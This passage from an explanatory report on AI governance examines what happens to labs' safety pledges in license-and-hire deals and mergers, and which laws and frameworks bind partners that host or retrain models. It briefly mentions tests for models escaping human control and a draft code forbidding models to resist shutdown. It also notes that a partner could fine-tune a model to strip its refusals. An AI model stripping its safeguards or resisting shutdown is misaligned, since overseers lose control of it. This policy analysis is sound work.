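These arrangements lasted because Google benefited from them too. Good researchers produce better products, and many would leave a lab that gave them no freedom. The ethics board and the military limit were different because they required Google to give up control or sales, and nobody outside the company could force it to. Hassabis's influence at Google also depended on his keeping his job.

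The weapons ban in the 2018 principles lasted almost seven years, even though Google could change it at any time. Employees had won the ban by protesting, and because it was public, they could see when Google removed it, but they could not reverse the decision. By 2026, companies that refused military work faced government threats of much larger losses than a staff protest could cause.

In July 2026 Hassabis called for a standards body within the US government to oversee every frontier lab, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Google could not abolish such a body by reorganising itself. But the body would be part of the same government that had just demanded AI for any lawful use, so it might do more to enforce DeepMind's safety testing than to enforce the promise about weapons.

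## What happens to a startup's promises when a large company licenses its models and hires its staff?

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff lapsed when Altman returned in November 2023. Four months later, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at Inflection, a smaller lab it had already invested in, and almost all accepted. It also paid to license Inflection's technology but didn't buy the company, which kept its chatbot, contracts and safety pledges.

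### How a license-and-hire deal works

Suppose investors have put $400 million into a startup that is struggling to keep up with larger labs. A technology company wants the team but not the business. The deal might go like this:

1. The buyer pays the startup $450 million for a non-exclusive license to its models and code. The startup still owns them and can license them to others.
2. The startup passes most of the money to its investors, who get back what they put in and a small profit. In return, they agree not to sue the buyer for taking the staff.
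3. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and most of the employees.
4. The startup keeps its name, customers, contracts and debts, and appoints a new chief executive.

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer gets the startup's people and technology, but also its lawsuits and unwanted products. A license-and-hire deal lets the buyer leave those behind. It can also be faster, because companies don't usually have to notify a competition regulator before they sign a license or hire someone.

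The startup's safety commitments stay behind too, as in the earlier example of Alder and Brant.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot that it designed to be emotionally intelligent and promoted as a coach, confidante and sounding board.

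Microsoft had invested in Inflection's funding rounds and given it a line of credit. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. The best public account of the terms is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), though the regulator blacked out the price and the number of staff. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

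Besides the job offers, there were four agreements:

- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the deal. This covered everything relevant to developing models and chatbots.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. They had to sign this before Microsoft would make the job offers.
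- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how it could spend the money.
- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of its own former employees for a while, to provide engineering and technical support.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection was not an option. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. So Inflection remained responsible for Pi, which people confided in, and at first relied on staff borrowed from Microsoft to help run the business. If Pi had begun to respond badly to users in distress, most of the people who knew how to fix it would have been working for Microsoft. In August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on free users' messages to save computing power, and let people export their conversations. By then its main business was selling AI to other companies.

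None of the terms in the CMA's published description concerns safety testing, although a redacted passage might.

### Why hiring a team can count as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control. UK law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so it doesn't have to be a whole company. But the UK Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about a ferry operator that buying "bare assets", such as a few machines, doesn't count. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had got more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately on the open market.

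Microsoft said it had not acquired Inflection. It said each employee had chosen individually to resign and take a new job, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said it had licensed the technology only so that its new staff could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit, and that Inflection still owned its products and could do what it liked with them.

The CMA found that almost the whole team had moved to Microsoft, with its shared knowledge, working habits and plans, and had continued its work on consumer AI there. The CMA thought this made the team worth more to Microsoft than the same number of people hired one at a time. It also reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a lab's models and code soon lose their value without the people who develop them. It concluded that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough to count as a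 merger, "even without further assets". The license strengthened the case but wasn't essential to it. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never before considered a hiring deal of this kind in practice.

Inflection's UK turnover was too small to give the CMA jurisdiction, so the regulator relied on market share. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60–70% of UK web visits to the chatbots in the CMA's data. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, accounted for no more than 5%, but any increase in share was enough for jurisdiction because the combined share was above 25%.

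The CMA then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had never attracted and kept many more users, and rivals could easily have copied its emotional intelligence if customers had come to value it. Inflection's corporate business had barely started, and the potential customers the CMA spoke to saw nothing that made it more attractive than established competitors.

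This reasoning is sound for a competition case, but a lab's market share is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A lab with almost no customers could have a model that is very good at designing viruses. If a large company hired that lab's staff and licensed the model, the CMA might clear the deal for the same reason it cleared this one. The CMA's decision also came late, more than five months after the deal took effect, when the former Inflection team was already working on Copilot.

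Still, the CMA established that a lab's work can move to another company even if the lab keeps its name, its models and its legal existence. A safety rule could use a similar test to apply the lab's duties to the company that takes over its work.

### What happened to Inflection's pledges

Inflection made the White House commitments in July 2023 (DailyAI, *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules*, 2024). In May 2024, two months after losing most of its staff, it also signed the stricter Seoul commitments. The UK government published a statement of support from Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection who was also a director of Microsoft. He called the commitments "such a crucial step forward" in managing the most severe risks.

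By signing the Seoul commitments, Inflection agreed to publish a safety framework. Signatories were to release details of their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Inflection missed that date. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included Inflection among the signatories that had not published a framework in March 2025, and still did that December.

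Inflection might have missed the deadline even if it had kept all its staff. Mistral, Zhipu, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published a framework by December 2025 either, and Microsoft hadn't hired their teams. The chipmaker Nvidia also missed the deadline and published later. The hiring deal is still a plausible explanation for Inflection, because writing a framework takes people who understand what a model can do and how to test it.

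Inflection might also argue that the promise no longer had much purpose, because the Seoul commitments apply to frontier models and the company had turned to selling AI tools to businesses. That is a fair argument about thresholds for future models, but a less convincing excuse for publishing nothing, since Inflection signed after it had changed direction and presumably knew what it planned to build.

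The people who left Inflection came under Microsoft's commitments. Microsoft had made the same White House pledge as Inflection, and both companies signed the Seoul commitments two months after the deal. Microsoft had no published safety framework when the team arrived, but by March 2025 it had published one, which METR lists as the Frontier Governance Framework. On paper, Suleyman's team moved to a company that did more to keep its Seoul commitments than Inflection did.

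This case is about as mild as we could expect, because both companies made the same pledges. But each signatory sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, so if Inflection had stayed independent and kept its promise, one more lab would have been setting them. Suleyman might have chosen stricter or looser limits than Microsoft did. After the deal, his team's work came under the limits of a much larger company with many other products to sell.

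### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, previously worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA.

Much of the public history comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage of the case.

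According to Garcia, the founders of Character.AI asked Google to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google researchers worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left that November, started the company and released a chatbot to the public about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing and received a note that it could convert into shares.

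On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's model. Google rehired both founders and several key employees, and gave up its convertible note. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, says that dozens of other employees went too and that Shazeer, one of the founders, has since moved to OpenAI.

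Garcia claimed that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting its brand, and that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If that were true, a large company could let a startup release a product that its own policies forbade, then take back the people and technology once the product proved popular.

The order of events fits this theory but doesn't prove that anyone planned it. Garcia herself alleged that Google had encouraged the founders to stay and keep developing LaMDA. The plan would also have been odd, since Google eventually paid $2.7 billion to get a license and rehire former employees. A simpler explanation is that Google was cautious in 2021, then valued the founders more after ChatGPT's success. Either way, Google's refusal to release LaMDA didn't stop the founders from offering a similar product to teenagers.

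### Could Google be liable?

Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app and had only invested in Character.AI and supplied it with services. Judge Anne Conway disagreed in May 2025 and let Garcia pursue two legal theories against Google.

One theory was that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is defective and causes harm, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into a defective product. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that people at Google had invented and first built the underlying model, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

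The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which required Garcia to show that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Conway accepted that Google's internal research on the dangers of its own chatbots could support a finding of actual knowledge. She also thought computing services tailored to one sophisticated customer differed from a service open to everybody.

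The claims against Google were mainly about its role before it licensed the model and hired the founders, especially as a supplier of technology and computing. Setzer died about five months before that deal, and Conway did not hold Google responsible on the basis of the deal alone. The deal mattered more to whether Garcia could sue Shazeer and De Freitas personally in Florida, because it supported her argument that the company had never really been separate from them. Conway gave her 90 days to look for evidence on that question.

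Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The technology industry group NetChoice (2025) and the Chamber of Progress supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that Twitter had not aided terrorists by letting them use its service like anyone else.

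The industry groups reasonably worry that if renting out computers could make a cloud company liable for whatever its customers build, the company might refuse small customers or demand to inspect their products. But Google's relationship with Character.AI was unusually close. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a product developed inside Google, spun out, and then brought partly back. A ruling limited to relationships like that would not affect most cloud contracts. It could still worry cloud companies that invest in AI labs, such as Microsoft and Amazon, because they do much more for those labs than rent them computers.

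No court decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026)). The agreement in Garcia's case included both founders as well as Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

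The Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court filings disclosed no terms, so we don't know how much Google paid, if anything. Settling doesn't mean Google accepted liability. But the ruling had given it a good reason to settle, because a trial might have exposed its internal research and set a precedent for its other partners.

### The company left behind goes bankrupt

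Character.AI kept operating for another two years without its founders. In November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a stricter limit than the founders had set. So a startup can still improve its safety rules after a license-and-hire deal, although this one was facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators at the time.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. This US process lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It is trying to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, and on 4 November the court approved rules for the bidding (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*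 (2026)).

Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive license to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). That is less than 1% of what Google paid in 2024 to license the company's technology and hire its founders. The prices aren't strictly comparable, because two years of progress in AI had made the technology less valuable, and a bankrupt seller can't wait for a better offer. But the drop is consistent with the CMA's view that a lab's technology quickly loses its value without its team.

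A license-and-hire deal can also make it harder for people harmed by the startup's product to collect compensation. They can still sue the startup, but it may have paid much of the license fee to its shareholders and lost the staff who could have brought in more money. If it then goes bankrupt, the claimants share whatever is left with its other creditors, and a US bankruptcy court can often let a buyer take the assets free of earlier claims. The families' claims against Google may have protected them better, because Google can afford to pay.

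US bankruptcy law restricts a company from selling customers' personal data if it has promised not to pass that data on. The court must first appoint an independent official to advise it on privacy, then approve the sale. The law has no similar rule for safety policies. If Character.AI were sold in bankruptcy and the buyer wanted to let teenagers back into open-ended chats, the bankruptcy process alone wouldn't necessarily stop it, though other laws might.

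### Adept, Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq

Amazon licensed technology from Adept, a startup building AI agents, and hired its chief executive and other staff in June 2024. Google made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, reportedly for $2.4 billion. Amazon and Google are both on the list of Seoul signatories published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, but neither startup is. The staff who moved therefore came under more safety commitments, at least formally. Cognition acquired Windsurf's remaining business within days, so the company serving Windsurf's customers no longer employed the researchers who had built its product.

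In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale prepared training data for several competing labs and also tested models for safety. A tester needs to be independent of the companies it assesses, and the deal could have reduced Scale's independence even if Scale kept every promise it had made. Meta's rivals also had reason to stop sharing confidential information with a company partly owned by a competitor.

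Nvidia made an even larger deal with Groq in December 2025, reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq designs chips for running AI models and doesn't train frontier models, so it had few safety commitments of this kind to lose.

### A full merger: SpaceX and xAI

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI lab, xAI. Because this was a full merger, SpaceX got the company along with its staff and models, and no startup was left with promises it lacked the staff to carry out.

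xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and unlike Inflection it had published a safety framework. METR listed a draft in March 2025, and xAI had replaced it with a finished version by that December. SpaceX is not a Seoul signatory. Buying xAI didn't cancel the pledge or the framework, but it didn't make SpaceX adopt them either. If SpaceX later moved the work on xAI's models to another part of the group, the pledge would stay with xAI and the work would continue elsewhere, much as it did at Inflection.

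The merger probably changed less than this suggests, because Musk ran both companies. Whether xAI follows its framework depends mostly on him, as it did before. The merger may matter more for military work. SpaceX earns a great deal from launching satellites for the US government, so it has more to lose than xAI did alone if it refuses a Pentagon request. Google was in a similar position when it signed its classified contract.

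### Who has to keep the promise?

The answer depends on the kind of promise and the kind of deal:

| | License-and-hire deal | Full merger | Sale in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public pledge or safety framework** | Stays with the startup; the buyer's own policies cover the staff who move | Stays with the lab, but the new owner can change or drop it | Doesn't normally bind whoever buys the assets |
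| **Contracts with customers** | Stay with the startup | Normally continue | The buyer can usually choose which to take over |
| **Claims over past harm** | Stay with the startup; the buyer answers for its own conduct | Stay with the lab, or pass to the buyer if the two become one company | Share what is left with other creditors |
| **Duties under statute** | Apply to each company for what it does | Apply to whoever does the regulated work | Apply to the new operator |

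A license-and-hire deal usually doesn't end a startup's voluntary promises. Inflection is still a signatory of both pledges, and nobody had to announce that its signatures no longer covered the team that made its models, so the change is easy to miss. If Inflection had publicly withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, journalists would probably have asked why. Instead, it remained on the list and didn't publish a framework.

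A deal can also improve safety, since a startup that is running out of money is unlikely to spend much on safety tests, while a large company can afford a proper testing team. Microsoft published a safety framework after hiring Inflection's staff, and Amazon published one after hiring Adept's. But none of these buyers had to take on the startup's commitments, and a company with no safety policy could have made the same deals.

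Character.AI's case turned out differently because Garcia could sue under ordinary product liability and negligence law instead of relying on a pledge. The judge allowed her to argue that Google shared the blame. She sued after her son had died, so the case couldn't prevent that harm, but it put pressure on both Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders, that no one could have applied by citing a voluntary commitment.

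## Whose safety rules apply once a partner holds the model?

Most partnerships are less drastic than the deals at Inflection and Character.AI. The lab keeps its staff and continues to train models, while a cloud company runs some of those models, sells access to them or builds them into its own software. Both companies have safety rules, and it isn't always clear whose apply. In practice, the partner's rules matter more as the partner gains control over the model, but most legal duties stay with the company that trained it.

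### Four ways a partner can hold a model

In the simplest arrangement, the lab rents servers and runs the model itself. The cloud company supplies the building, the power and the chips. The lab's staff choose the filters, watch for misuse, install updates and switch off old versions, so the lab's safety framework can apply in full.

A cloud company can also host the model and sell access to its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on Azure. The host has the customers' accounts, so it is usually the first to see suspicious use. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* gives customers part of the job of catching misuse. It requires anyone building on its AI services to detect fraudulent accounts and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. The lab can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before handing it over, but it may need the host's help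 to find out whether the model refuses them in use.

A partner that builds the model into a product makes more of the decisions. Microsoft "assumes operational responsibility" for finished products such as its assistant, Copilot. The company that makes such a product typically writes the standing instructions the model follows, decides whether it can read files or send emails, and chooses when to move to a newer version. A model that was fairly safe as a chatbot may be less safe once it can take actions in somebody's email account.

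A partner has the most control if it can copy the weights, alter them or train new models from them. It can then fine-tune the model (train it further) to remove the lab's refusals, and the lab can't update or recall the copies. A contract might oblige the partner to delete them, but the lab would have to trust the partner to comply or go to court. Microsoft may have this much control, because its license covers OpenAI's weights and fine-tuning code.

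The usual division of control looks like this, although a contract can change it:

| Arrangement | Filters | Monitoring | Updates | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab runs the model on rented servers | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Cloud company hosts it for customers | Lab trains in refusals; host and customers add filters | Mostly the host | Lab supplies them; host installs them | Host, perhaps at the lab's request |
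| Partner builds it into a product | Mostly the partner | Partner | Partner chooses the version | Partner, unless the lab runs the servers |
| Partner may alter the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |

One product can combine several of these arrangements. In July 2026 Microsoft began offering models operated by OpenAI inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, starting with GPT-5.6. Microsoft told customers' administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that this would give them new models sooner. It also planned to offer GPT-5.6 on Azure, where Microsoft operates the model itself. Administrators could block the version hosted by OpenAI, but that setting did not affect the Azure version.

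So two people could both be using GPT-5.6 in Copilot while different companies run it, and neither could tell from the model's name which company runs theirs. If OpenAI finds a flaw, it can presumably fix the version it runs straight away, but may have to wait for Microsoft to fix the other one.

### What the companies promise about each other's models

Microsoft's current framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), is the most explicit about models from other companies. Microsoft first benchmarks a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does very well, Microsoft tests it for five dangerous capabilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, helping with cyberattacks, working autonomously at an expert level, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Microsoft rates each risk as low, medium, high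 or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low before Microsoft deploys it. If Microsoft can't do that, it has promised to pause development and deployment.

Microsoft runs the first set of tests in two cases. One is when it "substantially" fine-tunes its own or another company's model, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This case clearly covers some models Microsoft receives from a partner.

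The other case is "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". OpenAI's leading models are in scope, so Microsoft should arguably test each one it receives, even those it doesn't modify. But the framework mostly concerns "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", and the laws it cites put the main duties on the company that trained the model. Microsoft could therefore read the sentence as covering only models for which it is legally responsible, and put an unmodified OpenAI model into Copilot without running these tests. Its broader AI governance programme would still apply, as would any joint review with OpenAI.

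OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation, and that some of its internal practices went further than the law required. The announcement covers security, incident response and model reporting, but does not mention copies held by partners.

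Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, dealt more directly with models given to partners. Once a model needed Anthropic's stricter safeguards, the company had to document how the model would meet those standards in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This rule is sensible because it keeps the lab responsible after the handover. But the partner never made the same commitment, so if Amazon changed how it monitored Claude's users, Anthropic would have to notice and persuade Amazon to reverse the change, unless their contract already covered the point.

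Amazon's safety framework, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops, so selling access to Claude does not bring Claude under it. Google also sells access to Claude, but its 2025 framework is about Google's own models.

There is a practical reason for writing the frameworks this way. A large cloud company may host hundreds of models, most of them small, and running a full set of biological weapons tests on each would waste a lot of expert time. The lab also knows its model better than the host does. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a host could test those models separately if it wanted to.

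### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft drew a clearer boundary in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for six weeks of public consultation. The draft describes how Microsoft wants its own MAI family of models to behave. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks above the policies of the business deploying a model, which rank above the user's preferences. Under the code, a model must never resist a person who tries to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and it must not hide information from human auditors. It needs new permission to continue an autonomous task past the agreed stopping point. If it can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the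 task.

According to the glossary, the code applies to MAI models, including those that other businesses deploy, but not to other models that Microsoft uses or hosts. As Hennis notes, whether the code applies depends on the model, not the product. For example, Microsoft has built MAI-Code-1.1-Flash into GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. The code covers Copilot's answer if Microsoft sends the user's request to that model, but not if it sends the request to an OpenAI model.

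There is a practical reason for this. A company gets a model to follow a code largely by training it, which a partner can do only if it has the right to retrain the weights rather than just run the model. If Microsoft retrained an OpenAI model and released the result as an MAI model, the code would presumably apply to it.

For now, the code has little practical effect on any model. Microsoft says it isn't using the draft to train its models and calls it a north star rather than a guarantee of how they perform today. It planned to release a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Microsoft does have internal rules for using other companies' models. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes two new chapters in its internal standard that separate the duties of a model's developer from those of the company that deploys it.

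### Protecting weights in another company's data centre

A lab's weights are only as secure as the least secure place that holds a copy. Each extra cloud company a lab uses gives thieves another place to look. The cloud company's staff pose a particular risk because they maintain the machines. Encryption protects a stored file, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so somebody with enough control over the machine may be able to copy them.

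Microsoft's framework requires stronger security as a model becomes more dangerous. For a high-risk model, the measures should stop most cybercriminal groups and insiders. Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can reach them, and has security teams imitate thieves. For a critical-risk model, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 11 and a half days to leave, which gives security staff time to notice.

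Microsoft acknowledges that the measures for critical-risk models need more work. It applies these security rules to models it must assess under the framework, so it is unclear whether they cover an unmodified OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft may well protect that model just as carefully, since it has contracts to honour and a reputation to lose.

The other companies' promises leave a similar gap. Anthropic's rule about partners' environments also covers security, but Amazon's and Google's security frameworks cover their own models, so Anthropic has to get protection for Claude through its contracts with them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls for outside audits, more information about past security incidents, and stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for OpenAI's staff to download the weights. Outsiders would need the same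 evidence from each partner that holds a copy of the weights.

The EU's AI Act puts some of this responsibility on the lab wherever the weights are stored. The provider of a high-risk frontier model must ensure adequate security for both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A lab that rents its servers therefore needs its supplier's cooperation to comply.

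New York's narrower rule requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A transfer that the licence allows is authorised, so the lab doesn't have to prevent it. The law counts unauthorised access to weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the theft of weights from a partner's data centre would not be reportable on its own.

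### Who counts as a provider or developer?

The AI Act assigns its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", meaning whoever "develops or has a general-purpose AI model developed" and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A licensee that adds an unmodified model to its office software did not develop the model, so it normally isn't the model's provider. It has separate duties for the software.

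The lab keeps its duties for the model in that case unless it explicitly excludes the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If Alder, the lab in the earlier example, holds a model back but Brant releases it in Europe, Alder may still be legally responsible for it, even though Alder can't repair or withdraw Brant's copy. The rule does at least mean that somebody has to test the model.

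The duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply, though providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to do so.

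A partner that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. This threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider or to anyone working on its behalf. If Alder pays Brant to continue training Alder's model, the result is still Alder's, however much computing Brant uses.

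California and New York use a different test. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025. New York passed its law that December, then amended it in March 2026 to follow California's more closely. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

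A licensee doesn't meet the definition of a frontier developer just by holding the model. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also train models, so they don't fit that description. But training one frontier model shouldn't make a company the developer of every model it hosts, since the New York law requires a developer's framework to cover its own frontier models.

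A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

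President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks both of these laws could be prime targets.

### When giving a partner the weights counts as deployment

New York's definition of "deploy" may matter more for shared models than its definition of a developer. A developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, even if the developer doesn't release the model to the public.

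Suppose Alder announces that its new model is too dangerous to release but lets its investor, Brant, use it under their license. Alder has probably deployed the model. If Alder is a large developer, it would have to publish a report with a summary of its risk tests and follow its own framework's procedure for reviewing safeguards before deployment. These requirements could expose a lab that tells the public it is holding a model back while its investor uses it.

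However, the definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exception is reasonable because a lab should be able to send an unfinished model to outside testers without first publishing a report. But a lab and a cloud investor that work closely together could describe a lot of early access as development. That description would be much harder to defend if Brant began to use the model in its products.

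An early bill in the New York State Legislature would have passed a developer's duties to anyone who received full intellectual property rights to its frontier model, as long as the seller kept no rights. The final law has no such clause. The clause could have covered a sale in bankruptcy, but it would not have covered a non-exclusive license like Microsoft's, because OpenAI keeps its rights. Under the final law, large developers must renew a disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This should help the regulator find the new owner, but it doesn't make the new owner responsible for testing the model.

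### What if the partner retrains the model?

Suppose Alder trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Brant licenses the weights and retrains the model for its own products, which it sells in Europe, California and New York. Brant has more than $500 million in revenue but has never trained a frontier model.

First suppose Brant uses 10% of Alder's original computing power, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU threshold is a third of Alder's total, or 10²⁶ operations, so Brant does not become a provider. Alder remains the provider of the original model.

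The position in the United States is less certain. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10²⁶ threshold includes both the original training and any later modifications. Brant's finished model has therefore used 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier model. But to be a frontier developer in New York, a person must have used, or intend to use, "at least as much computing power" as the threshold. There are two ways to read this:

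- Brant counts only its own computing. It used less than a third of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer.
- Brant also counts Alder's original training. It passes the threshold, as would anybody who fine-tuned Alder's model even slightly.

The first reading seems better. The second would make a hospital a frontier developer if it spent a few thousand dollars adapting the model to read medical notes, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. DWT also advises companies to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold. New York's regulator could settle the question, since it can make rules under the law.

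Now suppose Brant uses 40%, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That compute alone exceeds both the EU and American thresholds, so in the United States Brant must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.

In Europe, Brant becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission says a modifier need only document its own changes and the new training data. This seems to limit only the paperwork. The modified model is still far above the threshold for systemic risk, so Brant probably also has to test it and report serious incidents.

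| Duty for the retrained model | Brant uses 10% | Brant uses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably not Brant; Alder must have one for its own models | Brant, under the California and New York laws |
| Test for catastrophic risks | Probably no new legal duty for Brant | Brant in the US, as its framework sets out, and probably in the EU |
| Report serious incidents | Alder, if the retrained version still counts as its model | Brant in the US, and probably in the EU |

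The result at 10% is hard to justify on safety grounds. If a company trained a model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU would presume that the model had systemic risk, and the company would have to test it. Brant can use the same amount of computing to improve a much stronger model without becoming a provider. It could probably remove the model's refusals with far less.

The case for a high threshold is that regulators can't inspect every fine-tuned model, and most are harmless. The Commission also wants businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on all the original lab's duties. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is a poor guide to danger in this case because Alder has already paid for most of the training that makes the model capable.

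The results also depend on the size of the original model, because the EU threshold is a proportion and the two states use a fixed number. If Alder had trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, Brant's 40% would be 8 × 10²⁵, so Brant would be a provider in Europe but probably not a frontier developer in the United States. If Alder had used 2 × 10²⁷, Brant's 10% would be 2 × 10²⁶, and the result would be reversed. As models get larger, a partner can make bigger changes without becoming a provider in Europe, but smaller proportional changes bring it under the state laws.

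If a partner doesn't know how much computing the lab used and can't estimate it, the EU threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, according to Freshfields. Microsoft uses the same fallback in its own framework. Brant's 10% is about nine times that threshold, so Brant would become a provider after all. In practice, a close partner will often know how much computing the lab used, especially if it owned the machines.

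### Does the less cautious company decide?

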